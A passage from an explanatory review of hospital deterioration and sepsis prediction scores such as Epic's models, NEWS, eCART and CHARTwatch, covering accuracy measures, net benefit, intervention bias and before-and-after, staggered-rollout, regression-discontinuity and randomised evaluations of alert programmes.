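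Australian researchers van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues found a similar trade-off between accuracy and workload in *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools* (January 2026). They compared four points charts and rule sets on 683,617 admissions to 11 hospitals. NEWS2 had the best AUROC, 1.6% above that of Q-ADDS, a chart from Queensland. But Q-ADDS had a higher positive predictive value at every alert level and produced fewer alerts, with 1.0 to 3.8 per 100 patient-days compared with 1.9 to 5.5 for NEWS2. A hospital with few staff to respond to alerts might choose Q-ADDS, as long as it checks how many deteriorations the chart would miss.

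### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and a common reason for deterioration. Epic's software includes a separate score for it, which hundreds of US hospitals were using by June 2021. That month, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the score. They studied 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, in which the software had computed the score every 15 minutes. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

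One reason for the gap was the definition of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the team considered imprecise. Timing also mattered, because the Michigan researchers discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Otherwise, a score that rises because a doctor has begun treatment can look accurate even though the doctor learns nothing from it.

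Later work showed that the model's accuracy depended on the hospital. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The hospitals that most needed sepsis warnings therefore tended to get less accurate ones.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, published in April 2026, the first version was a regression with fixed weights. The second uses boosted trees and a clinical definition of sepsis, and Epic's customers train it on their own patients. In February 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems and 227,091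 stays. These are much better than the first version's 0.63, although some of the difference may come from how each study defined sepsis and counted predictions. The positive predictive value was still low, and the number of alerts was high. Because each hospital's model is trained locally, one hospital's results are a weak guide to another's.

As with NEWS, the results for version 2 depend on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, from June 2026, reported both for the same patients. The AUROC was 0.86 by hospital stay, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. It fell to 0.62 by individual prediction, with a positive predictive value of about 4%, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A model can identify patients who will get sepsis at some point in their stay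 and still be poor at predicting when. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a nurse deciding whether to see a patient now.

Researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. TechTarget reports that they found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model and 0.79 for the EDI. The sepsis figure probably reflects mostly the first version of the model, since the June 2026 study reports only three earlier validations of the second version.

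### Differences between hospitals, patients and years

At Yale, every score had its highest AUROC at the same hospital, and all but MEWS had their lowest at another. From the first hospital to the second, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.87 for eCART, from 0.87 to 0.78 for NEWS and from 0.86 to 0.73 for the EDI. At the second hospital, even MEWS had a higher AUROC than the EDI.

Differences between the hospitals' patients probably explain much of this variation. At the hospital with the highest AUROC, a quarter of the patients were under 40 and only 1.3% of stays included a transfer from a ward to intensive care. A healthy 30-year-old is easy to rank as lower risk than a sick 80-year-old. At the hospital with the lowest AUROC, the median age was 73 and 5.5% of stays included a transfer. More of the stable patients there had heart, lung or kidney disease, which can make their readings look like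 those of patients in danger. A hospital may therefore have a low AUROC because its patients are harder to rank, even if it uses the same software as its neighbours and the software works as designed.

Some models keep their accuracy in new places. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a sepsis model built at Duke in four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health, where its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. Sepsis models may have an easier task in emergency departments than on the wards. One earlier validation of the second version of Epic's sepsis model covered only emergency patients and found an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.86 in the study that included inpatients.

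Accuracy can also change over time. The Yale records cover years before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but the main results combine them, which would hide any decline. Laboratories change their tests, as St. Michael's did with troponin, and vendors replace their models. The Michigan records ended in October 2019, the study appeared 20 months later, and Epic released the new version 17 months after that. A hospital that read the study in 2023 could have been using a version that the researchers had not tested.

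### Adding clinical notes

Doctors' and nurses' notes contain information that vital signs lack, so developers have hoped that using the notes would reduce false alarms. To test this, Kotula and colleagues trained neural networks on 284,302 patients in Chicago and evaluated them on 248,055 in Wisconsin. One network used 55 items of structured data, such as vital signs and laboratory results. The others also used medical terms that software had extracted from the notes, in five formats.

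Adding the notes did little to improve the predictions, and some formats made them worse. The best model with notes had the same AUROC as the model without them, 0.870. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Guessing would have scored about 0.012 on this measure. The model without notes scored 0.199, and those with notes scored between 0.158 and 0.208.

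The most influential terms included "nothing by mouth", chemotherapy and dialysis. These identify seriously ill patients, but the structured data may already show this. Extracting terms also loses much of what a note can convey, such as a nurse's remark that a patient seems different from this morning, which has no obvious medical code. The result therefore applies to lists of terms, and models that use the full text might do better.

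### Net benefit

A higher AUROC does not show how much a hospital would gain by switching scores. Net benefit puts correct and false alerts on one scale:

net benefit = (true alerts / patients) − (false alerts / patients) × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the lowest risk at which a clinician would want to act. If p is 10%, the clinician accepts nine false alerts for each true one, so each false alert offsets one ninth of a true one. *Early detection of sepsis utilizing deep learning* (2019) explains this weight as the harm of an unnecessary intervention relative to the benefit of a necessary one.

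The earlier example of 1,000 ward patients had 18 true alerts and 97 false ones. For a clinician who would act at a 10% risk of deterioration, the net benefit is 18 − 97/9, or about 7 per 1,000 patients. The alerts are worth as much as catching seven deteriorations with no false alarms. A clinician who would act only at a 20% risk counts each false alert as a quarter of a true one. The net benefit is then 18 − 97/4, or about −6, so this clinician would be better off without the alerts. A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of values of p, resetting the alert threshold each time, and compares the score with alerting on everyone or on no one.

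### Two million admissions in Denmark

A study of 15 Danish hospitals used net benefit to ask whether complex models are worth the trouble. Its preprint, *Complex models, marginal benefits*, covered 2.16 million admissions from 2018 to 2023, and *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in 2026. The researchers compared four scores for predicting death within 24 hours:

| Score | What it uses | AUROC |
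|---|---|---|
| XGB-EWS | Boosted trees with vital signs, age, sex, laboratory results and medical history | 0.932 |
| DEWS | NEWS-Light plus age and sex | 0.908 |
| NEWS | The standard chart | 0.902 |
| NEWS-Light | NEWS without blood pressure and temperature | 0.879 |

XGB-EWS was clearly the best at ranking patients by risk. Yet even at the threshold that favoured it most, its net benefit exceeded that of NEWS by only 1.8 correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients. Few patients die within 24 hours, and NEWS already gives a high score to most of those who do. A model can also raise its AUROC by ranking low-risk patients more accurately, but this doesn't change which patients trigger an alert if they all remain below the alert threshold.

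In *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, Yesil (2026) summarizes the published figures as similar overall but sharply different by patient group. The final analysis covered 2,080,765 encounters and found a maximum gain of 1.9 per 10,000. The gain was 0.9 among patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4 and 78.1 among those with a NEWS of 7 or more.

These numbers are consistent if the high-scoring group was small. At Yale, 1.8% of readings had a NEWS of 7 or more. If the group made up 1% of encounters, a gain of 78.1 within it would add about 0.8 per 10,000 to the overall figure, and the low-scoring patients would supply most of the rest. Adding the groups' gains gives an approximate total, because each group's maximum may occur at a different threshold.

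Yesil concludes that hospitals should reserve complex models for patients who are already unstable. But the gain in this group is less than one patient in 100, and the Royal College of Physicians already recommends an emergency assessment for all of them. A better model could help staff decide whom to see first or who needs an intensive care bed, but it would not alert them to patients whom NEWS had missed.

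The preprint also suggests that hospitals could use NEWS-Light to save about three minutes per encounter, equivalent to 98 full-time posts a year. Leaving out blood pressure and temperature reduced correct identifications by only 0.1 per 10,000 for patients with a NEWS of 0 to 4, but by 60.2 per 10,000 for those with a score of 7 or more. A nurse needs both readings to know which group a patient is in, so a ward could not simply stop taking them for low-risk patients.

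The Danish result is compatible with eCART's large lead at Yale, because most of the Yale events were transfers to intensive care and the Danish study counted only deaths. A complex model may offer more to a hospital that wants to predict transfers than to one that wants to predict deaths. If staff accept nine false alerts for each true one, the Yale figures imply that eCART's net benefit at the high-risk threshold is about 11 per 10,000 readings higher than that of NEWS.

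### Intervention bias

Ward patients in old records received treatment, which affects every accuracy figure calculated from those records. Suppose a score flags 100 patients, each with a 40% chance of deteriorating without treatment. Staff treat 80 of them and reduce the risk for each of those 80 to 10%.

| | Patients | Would deteriorate without treatment | Did deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 80 | 32 | 8 |
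| Untreated | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 16 |

The score's positive predictive value appears to be 16%, although 40 of the patients needed help. Better care makes the score look less accurate. A model trained on these records would also underestimate patients' risk without treatment, estimating 16% when it is 40%.

The Danish researchers used propensity weighting to reduce this bias. A propensity score is a patient's estimated chance of receiving treatment, given their recorded characteristics. In a common version of the method, researchers set aside the treated patients and give extra weight to untreated patients who resemble them. Here each patient had an 80% chance of treatment, so each untreated patient represents five people. The 20 untreated patients then count as 100 and their 8 deteriorations as 40, which gives the true risk of 40%.

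This works only if the record contains whatever led staff to treat some patients and not others. Suppose the 80 treated patients looked worse to the doctors, who did not write this down. Their risk of deteriorating without treatment was 45%, and that of the other 20 patients was 20%. If nobody had been treated, 40 of the 100 would have deteriorated. But only 4 of the untreated patients deteriorated, and weighting counts them as 20, half the correct number. Weighting can also give too high a number if many of the untreated patients are dying and have declined treatment.

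The method is least reliable for the sickest patients, because staff treat nearly all of them. If staff treated 98 of 100 such patients, each of the two untreated patients would represent 50 people. The large Danish gain among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more probably depends heavily on these large weights. Yesil also notes that an analysis of the records cannot account for undocumented decisions at the bedside.

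Treatment can make a score look better as well as worse. If an alert leads a doctor to move a patient to intensive care as a precaution, the transfer counts as a correct prediction. At four of the seven Yale hospitals, rapid response nurses received mobile alerts, and clinicians could see the EDI and Rothman scores. Edelson and colleagues were somewhat reassured that results were similar with and without mobile alerts. The AUROC for NEWS was higher than for the EDI by 0.012 to 0.031 at the four hospitals with alerts and by 0.012 to 0.057 at the other three.

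### From correct alerts to prevented events

Even with perfect data, a correct prediction is useful only if someone can change the outcome. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) describes the limits of accuracy figures. Schuler and Liu had also worked on the evaluation of Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor.

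They begin with a model that makes one prediction per patient, tested on records from before anyone responded to its alerts. The number of true alerts is the most events that the system could prevent, since the response will sometimes fail and the model cannot help patients it misses. If the response multiplies every patient's risk by the same ratio ρ, then:

events prevented = (1 − ρ) × true alerts

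At the high-risk threshold at Yale, eCART flagged 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS. If responding to alerts prevented one in ten of the flagged deteriorations, regardless of the patient, switching from NEWS to eCART would have prevented about 147 more at the seven hospitals over more than four years. The actual share cannot be determined from stored records and could be zero, in which case the switch would have prevented no additional deteriorations.

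The assumption that all patients benefit equally may also be wrong. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models that each catch 100 events and miss 100. One finds patients who are beyond help, and the other finds patients who would respond to treatment. Both have the same sensitivity, but only the second can help clinicians prevent harm. The Danish results suggest this is a practical concern. Adding age and sex to NEWS-Light raised its AUROC above that of the full NEWS because older patients are more likely to die, but they are not necessarily the patients a rapid response team can help most.

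Repeated predictions make accuracy harder to measure on past records. If a nurse responds to the first alert by giving oxygen or fluids, the patient's later readings change. The stored readings come from a stay in which nobody responded to that alert, so they cannot show how many more alerts would follow or whether those would be correct. Schuler and colleagues therefore reject the common practice of pooling every reading into one table of true and false alerts. They also reject tests that run a model a set time before each event, because ward staff do not know when the event will happen.

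They find it more useful to count only the first alert of each stay and treat any later event as a potential success. This gives an upper limit on the events the system could prevent, and a fair estimate of the number of alerts if staff ignore repeats. Edelson and colleagues count flagged stays in a similar way, but they calculate AUROCs and positive predictive values from individual readings. They also acknowledge not knowing how many of the patients their scores identified were already causing concern to ward staff.

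## Non-randomised studies of deterioration alerts in use

To find out whether an alert changes patients' outcomes, researchers have to compare patients whose staff received alerts with similar patients whose staff did not. Random assignment to the two groups is the fairest method, but Gallo and colleagues write that cost, technical problems and ethical concerns make this difficult for many hospitals. Most evaluations have instead compared patients before and after the launch, patients at sites that launched at different times, or patients with scores just above and just below the alert threshold.

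### Before and after the launch

Thomas Nahass and colleagues at RWJBarnabas and Rutgers University published the most recent large study, a before-and-after comparison, in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. It covered 23,132 high-risk patients (those with an EDI score above 60) at 11 hospitals. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, in-hospital mortality among these patients was 23.1% before the launch and 18.6% after it. Rapid response activations rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

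The 4.5-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Rutgers Health gives no confidence interval, but if about half the patients came from each period, the margin of error would be roughly one point either way, or somewhat more after allowing for differences between hospitals.

After adjusting for patients' risk, the researchers found that the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) fell by 18%. Without the adjustment, the fall was 24%, so the later patients were probably less ill to begin with. An 18% fall in odds lowers a death rate of 23.1% to about 19.8%, a relative fall of only 14%. Pennic describes the 18% as a reduction in mortality and writes that the study proved the alerts caused it, but a before-and-after comparison cannot prove causation.

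The main weakness of this design is that other things change over the same months. Hospitals hire staff, treatments improve and the mix of patients shifts. The Kaiser Permanente study, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, cites research on 292 Australian hospitals where deaths were already falling before the hospitals introduced rapid response systems and kept falling afterwards. Anyone who compared only the averages before and after would have credited the new systems with the whole fall.

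Rutgers Health mentions adjusting for patients' risk but not for such a trend. That adjustment could be made because the hospitals did not all start together. Becker's Hospital Review dates the first pilot to May 2023, at Robert Wood Johnson University Hospital, and says three more hospitals tested the model later that year.

Using the score to define the high-risk group can also bias the results. If nurses take readings more often once they know about the alerts, they will catch more brief spikes, and some patients who would have stayed below 60 under the old routine will count as high-risk. These patients are less ill, so the group's death rate falls even if nobody's care improves. Early treatment could also raise the group's death rate by keeping milder cases below 60 and leaving only the sickest patients above it.

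The rise in rapid response activations provides a rough check on the fall in deaths. For every 100 high-risk stays, about 12 more had an activation and, after adjustment, about three fewer ended in death. If the extra activations explained the whole difference in deaths, the teams saved one life for roughly every four additional patients they saw, which would be a remarkably large effect for a visit that often lasts half an hour. The teams may also have reached other patients sooner, which a count of activations would not show, but some of the fall probably has other causes.

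### Choosing the periods to compare

Before-and-after results also depend on which months the researchers choose. *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) evaluated VitalCare at the Presbyterian Medical Center in Jeonju, South Korea. VitalCare is a neural network that estimates a ward patient's risk of death, resuscitation or unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours.

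The main finding is a fall in Code Blue calls, which summon staff to resuscitate a patient. The hospital averaged 10.57 calls per 1,000 patients a year from 2019 to 2022 and had 7.93 in 2023, a fall of 25%. But the hospital launched VitalCare in March 2023, so the "after" year includes two months without it. The rate had also varied between the earlier years. It was 9.32 in 2021, and the fall from that rate to the 2023 rate is 15%.

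The same researchers also compared the winter before the launch (5,375 admissions) with the following winter (5,780 admissions). This is a better comparison because it removes the effect of the season, though not of any longer trend. Deaths fell from 19.7 to 16.8 per 1,000 admissions, but the change was not statistically significant. Unplanned transfers to intensive care fell from 69.4 to 60.7 per 1,000, which Kim and colleagues report as significant (P = 0.03).

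That P value appears to come from a one-tailed test, which checks for a change only in the expected direction. The researchers report using such tests for adverse events when they had predicted the direction in advance. A two-tailed test on the same figures gives about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The first affiliation listed on the paper is AITRICS, which develops VitalCare, although the researchers declare no conflicts of interest.

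### Adding patients without alerts

The evaluation of CHARTwatch in Toronto, which Amol Verma and colleagues published in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* in September 2024, followed wards without the software as well as the general medicine ward that used it. The main outcome was non-palliative death, meaning the death in hospital of a patient who was not receiving palliative care. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that reviews research for emergency doctors, gives the rates:

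| | Admissions | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, with CHARTwatch | 13,649 | 2.1% | 1.6% | −0.5 points |
| Heart, kidney and lung wards, without it | 8,470 | 2.1% | 1.9% | −0.2 points |

A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the second change from the first, which leaves a fall of 0.3 points. It assumes that, without the software, deaths would have changed by the same proportion or amount on both sets of wards.

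Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reported a "significant" fall of 26%. This is the adjusted before-and-after estimate for general medicine (relative risk 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). The interval is compatible with anything from a fall of almost half to no change. When Verma and colleagues took the other wards into account, the relative risk was 0.79, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.24, which includes a 24% increase in deaths. Among patients who triggered at least one alert, deaths fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, but this estimate was also too imprecise to rule out no effect.

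The pandemic weakens the comparison further. The "after" period ran from November 2020 to June 2022, and the pandemic may have changed a general medicine ward more than a cardiology ward. The researchers excluded patients with COVID-19 or influenza, but this could not restore the earlier patient mix or working conditions.

CHARTwatch sends the palliative care team a daily list of newly flagged patients. If a flagged patient moves to palliative care and then dies, the death may no longer count as non-palliative. Some of the fall in non-palliative deaths could therefore reflect more dying patients receiving palliative care, which may benefit them, rather than deaths prevented.

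The SGEM calculates that reclassifying seven patients would have made the main result non-significant. It also notes that four of the researchers invented CHARTwatch and may acquire shares in the start-up that bought it. The SGEM's guest reviewer also had a connection, as Unity Health's director of AI commercialisation.

In 2024, Levin and colleagues published a study comparing patients with and without alerts over the same period at Mount Sinai in New York. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes the study, which included 2,740 adults in four medical and surgical units. The software created alerts for both groups but sent them for only one, either to the patients' nurses and doctors or to a rapid response team of intensive care doctors.

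This approach largely removes the problem of trends over time, and the same software identifies the high-risk patients in both groups. However, the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the comparison included only four units. If the units with live alerts also had more experienced nurses, the results could not separate the effect of the alerts from the effect of the nurses' experience. The hospital credits the alerts with allowing earlier intervention and suggests that this could save lives.

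### Staggered rollout at Kaiser Permanente

When a health system introduces alerts at its hospitals in stages, researchers can compare each hospital's outcomes before and after launch, and use the hospitals still waiting to track how outcomes are changing without the alerts. Kaiser Permanente introduced the Advance Alert Monitor this way at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019.

No hospital had scores from before the programme started there, so Escobar and colleagues found comparison patients by running the model over stored records from every site. They identified 43,949 stays in which the score passed the alert threshold. In 15,487 of these, the programme was running and a nurse received the alert. The other 28,462 were the comparison stays, which would have produced an alert if the programme had been running.

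Of the patients with live alerts, 15.8% died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% of those without. Some of that gap came from differences between hospitals, patients and years. The researchers adjusted for illness, diagnosis, age and resuscitation wishes, gave each hospital its own baseline, and fitted a flexible curve to the trend over time. After these adjustments, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval [CI] 0.78 to 0.90). Patients with live alerts were also less likely to go to intensive care (relative risk 0.91, 95% CI 0.84 to 0.98) and went home sooner.

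Escobar and colleagues estimated an absolute reduction in mortality of 3.8 percentage points, or about one death avoided for every 26 patients who reached the threshold. Most patients never reached it, so the reduction across all ward patients was 3.0 deaths per 1,000.

Other changes that coincide with the software's launch at a hospital can still bias a study of a staggered rollout, and so can the order of the launches. Kaiser started with the three hospitals with the highest expected numbers of deaths and transfers, and drew lots for their order. It ordered the other 16 by geography and the availability of its implementation teams. If managers had sent the teams first to hospitals that were already improving, the programme would have looked better than it was.

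The study also had few hospitals still waiting to launch in its final months, so its estimate of what would have happened without the programme during that period depends heavily on the fitted curve. Six hospitals launched between mid-November 2018 and mid-January 2019, and the study closed at the end of February. The last hospital contributed only 71 patients with live alerts.

Escobar and colleagues also analysed the 504,889 stays that never reached the alert threshold, to find out whether the alerts drew attention away from other patients. The relative risk of death in these stays was 0.97 (interval 0.93 to 1.02), so there was no sign of harm. This result also counts against the idea that care was simply improving for everyone, though not conclusively, because better care for very sick patients would have had little effect on people who were never very sick.

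Kaiser's study is the oldest of the six, and its data end before the pandemic. The RWJBarnabas study also measured deaths, with a different score in a different group of hospitals, and its adjusted result is similar in size. But Kaiser's study is still the stronger evidence that an alert programme can reduce deaths, because it had about 50% more high-risk patients and explicitly adjusted for time.

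### Just above and just below the threshold

Stanford's study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below the arbitrary alert cutoff. A patient whose EDI score reaches 65.0 sets off an alert, but one whose score peaks at 64.9 does not. The two are almost equally ill, and a small measurement error could have put either of them on the other side of the cutoff. They are also likely to be similar in ways nobody recorded, such as how worried their families are.

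Too few patients scored exactly 65 for a direct comparison, so Gallo and colleagues used everyone within 7 points of it. They plotted the share of patients with an event against the highest score of each stay, and fitted one line to patients below 65 and another to those above. If the alert had no effect, the two lines should meet at 65. A gap between them there estimates the alert's effect on patients at the threshold.

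The events were rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. Of 9,938 patients admitted to four general medical units in 2021 and 2022, 963 were close enough to the threshold to count. Gallo and colleagues found a gap of 10.4 percentage points in favour of the alert, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 20.1. The separate estimates were much less certain:

| Outcome | Change at the threshold, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
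|---|---|---|
| Any of the three events | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| Any of the three events or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |

The design fails if people can manipulate the score. A nurse who wanted to avoid an alert might delay entering a bad reading, and patients would then bunch just below 65. Gallo and colleagues found no such bunching, and no jump in age or chronic illness at the threshold. They also repeated the analysis on patients from earlier months and other units, whose staff had received no alerts. The gap among these patients was 2.7 points in the opposite direction and not significant, as one would expect if the alert had caused the original gap.

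The result depends on how wide a band of scores around 65 the researchers include. Widening the band adds patients but makes them less alike. The estimate favoured the alert at every width they tried, but the confidence interval included zero when the band extended more than 9 points on either side. The result also applies only to patients with scores near 65. A patient at 85 may be so obviously ill that staff learn nothing from an alert, and one at 40 may have little to gain. Gallo and colleagues suggest that hospitals could move the threshold over time to measure the effect at other scores.

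The choice of events makes the results harder to interpret. Stanford's alert brings the patient's nurse and doctor together, and if the doctor is already dealing with the problem, nobody needs to call the rapid response team. Fewer calls could then mean that someone else responded to the same deterioration. At RWJBarnabas, the alert goes straight to the team, and the programme was supposed to work partly by activating the team more often. Because the number of calls can rise or fall when a system is working as intended, deaths are a better basis for comparing programmes, but the Stanford study was far too small to detect a realistic change in deaths.

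### Score, staff or workflow

Each hospital introduced more than a score:

| Programme | What came with the score | Evidence of a change in care |
|---|---|---|
| RWJBarnabas | Staff training, alerts in the record, texts to the response team | More team activations |
| Kaiser Permanente | Remote nurses, dedicated response nurses, rescue and palliative care procedures | Fewer deaths without a palliative care referral; no clear change in treatment |
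| Stanford | A meeting between nurse and doctor, with a checklist | Fewer calls, transfers and arrests combined |
| CHARTwatch | A protocol for high-risk patients, nurse assignments, palliative care lists | Nurses used the risk groups for monitoring and assignments |
| Mount Sinai | Assessment by ward staff or intensive care doctors | Earlier intervention, according to the hospital |
| VitalCare | A web page with scores, alarms and readings | More oxygen, tests and other orders after an alarm |

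The people who ran these programmes mostly agree that the score was only part of the cause. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the RWJBarnabas study, told Rutgers Health that the fall in deaths was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm." The researchers think training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the response team all contributed. Stanford's plan for its study, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, defined the intervention as the model, the method of delivery and the workflow together.

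Kaiser's programme included dedicated rapid response nurses, on duty at all hours. These nurses might save lives with a simpler score, or with no score, if they visited the patients who worried the ward staff most. Every hospital received the nurses and the software together, so the study can't show how much either contributed.

Escobar and colleagues also could not find out what staff did differently. They found no clinically significant changes in how often staff took vital signs, which treatments they gave or what patients decided about resuscitation. If the alerts saved lives, it may have been because patients received the same treatments a few hours earlier, since the researchers could not identify exactly when clinicians acted after an alert. They also do not rule out that the hospitals' general culture improved and the software had little effect.

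VitalCare produced nearly the opposite pattern, with a clearer change in care than in deaths. The hospital in Jeonju had no rapid response system, and doctors and nurses used the scores as they saw fit. The software had recorded alarms silently before the launch, so Kim and colleagues could compare what staff did after the same kind of alarm before and after it. The share of ward patients with a new or changed oxygen order within two hours of a first moderate alarm rose from 3.9% in the winter before the launch to 9.4% a year later. For high alarms it rose from 3.8% to 17.7%, although each group had only about 200 patients. A visible score can apparently change what doctors order even without a rapid response system, though some of the rise may reflect other changes at the hospital.

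A score does little if nobody responds to it. Escobar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bedoya and colleagues, in which an automated version of NEWS changed neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care. The alerts were so frequent that they frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored them.

The RWJBarnabas result also suggests that the response to an alert may matter more than a small advantage in accuracy. NEWS, which can be calculated on paper, was more accurate than the EDI in the Yale comparison by Edelson and colleagues. If the fall in deaths at RWJBarnabas was real, its hospitals achieved it with what may have been the less accurate score. Sending NEWS alerts to the same teams could have worked as well or better, but none of these studies compared two scores with the same response.

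Stanford's design comes closest to isolating the effect of the alert. Patients who scored just above and just below the alert threshold of 65 were on the same units, in the same months, with staff who had received the same training. General awareness or a better culture should have helped both groups equally, so the gap in outcomes at the threshold is evidence that the alert had an effect. The design cannot separate the effect of the message from that of the meeting and checklist that followed.

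The response in Toronto involved more than phone alerts. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, Verma and colleagues tested the alerts together with a pathway for high-risk patients. The programme also changed during the study. Future Medicine's *AI-Powered Tool Reduces Hospital Death Risk by 26%, Study Reveals* reports that staff received predictions three times a day at first, then hourly from January 2021.

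None of the six studies tested explanations separately. RWJBarnabas included the main reason for the alert in its text messages, so its overall result includes any benefit from giving that reason. VitalCare showed the score's trend alongside individual readings, which let staff look for a cause but did not show which readings had raised the score. Stanford asked the nurse and doctor to work out the cause together, and CHARTwatch's alerts gave no reason.

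If Kaiser's result is right, a programme can reduce deaths even if its software does not explain its scores to ward staff. But a remote nurse read the chart before contacting the hospital and could pass on what they found, so the response team did not have to rely on the score alone. To measure what an explanation adds, a hospital would have to send the same alerts to similar staff, with reasons for some patients and without them for others.

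## Randomised trials of deterioration alerts

The studies at Kaiser Permanente and RWJBarnabas could not rule out that something besides the alerts had lowered the number of deaths. Random assignment addresses this problem because the groups with and without alerts should then be alike in everything else, including things nobody recorded. Only a few hospitals have tested deterioration alerts this way, and their results conflict.

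### Randomising patients or wards

The simplest trial design randomises patients individually. Kollef, Chen and colleagues used it on eight medical units of Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis in *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014). When the software flagged a patient, a random number generator determined whether the rapid response nurse received the alert or the computer stored it unseen.

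The same staff look after both groups, so a nurse who learns from the alerts which signs matter will look for them in other patients too. In St. Louis, the rapid response nurse phoned the doctor for 29% of the patients whose alerts went through and 20% of those whose alerts stayed hidden. This contamination makes the two groups' care more alike, so a useful alert can appear to have no effect.

The trial of CONCERN, which estimates risk from nurses' record-keeping, randomised whole units. Clinicians move around the hospital, so randomising individual patients or clinicians would have mixed the groups, as Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. A computer assigned 37 units to show CONCERN's coloured risk icon and 37 to usual care.

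Randomising units has a statistical cost. Patients on one unit share nurses, doctors and often a type of illness, so their outcomes tend to be similar and each extra patient adds less information. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

m is the average number of patients per unit, and ρ measures how alike patients on the same unit are, from 0 to 1. CONCERN included 60,893 hospital stays, about 823 per unit. If ρ were only 0.001, the design effect would be 1.8, and the trial would be as informative as one that randomised about 33,000 stays individually.

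Patients also change units. Rossetti and colleagues assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If a patient spent three days on a ward with the icon, moved to a ward without it and had a cardiac arrest the next morning, the arrest would count as a usual-care event, although staff on the first ward had three days to act. For length of stay, they assigned the whole stay to the group where the patient had spent the most time. This mixing usually makes an effect look smaller, but it can distort the result in either direction if the icon influences which patients move.

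Randomising whole hospitals avoids most of these problems, but few trials can recruit enough hospitals for randomisation to produce similar groups. One remedy is a crossover trial, in which each hospital or ward spends one period with the new system and another without it, so it serves as its own comparison.

### Two trials in St. Louis

Bailey and colleagues (2013) describe the first St. Louis trial, a crossover on eight general wards, in *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients hospitalized*. Between 2007 and 2011, software estimated which patients would need intensive care and, on the wards with live alerts, sent the nurse manager a text page.

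The alerts identified patients at higher risk. Of the 2,353 who reached the alert threshold, 15.2% went to intensive care and 10.4% died, compared with 2.9% and 1.2% of the 17,678 who did not. But among the patients who reached the threshold, those on wards with live alerts were just as likely to die or go to intensive care as those on the other wards.

Kollef and colleagues suspected that the alerts had gone to someone who could do too little in response. In their own trial, the alert went to a rapid response nurse who had no other duties and had to respond within 20 minutes. The nurse assessed the patient using the Modified Early Warning Score and discussed the next steps with the rapid response team's doctor or the patient's own doctors.

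| Outcome | Alert sent (286 patients) | Alert hidden (285 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Death in hospital | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 18.5% | 21.8% |
| Median stay | 4.5 days | 5.3 days |

Only the difference in length of stay was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Kollef and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in intensive care transfers from 20% to 12%. For deaths, the confidence interval ran from a halving of the odds to a 76% increase, which includes the 16% lower risk that Kaiser reported.

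The researchers also thought they had started the trial too late. Calls to the rapid response team from these units had risen from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012. Nurses were therefore already calling for help far more readily before the trial began, and the alert could help only where usual care still missed deterioration.

### The CONCERN trial

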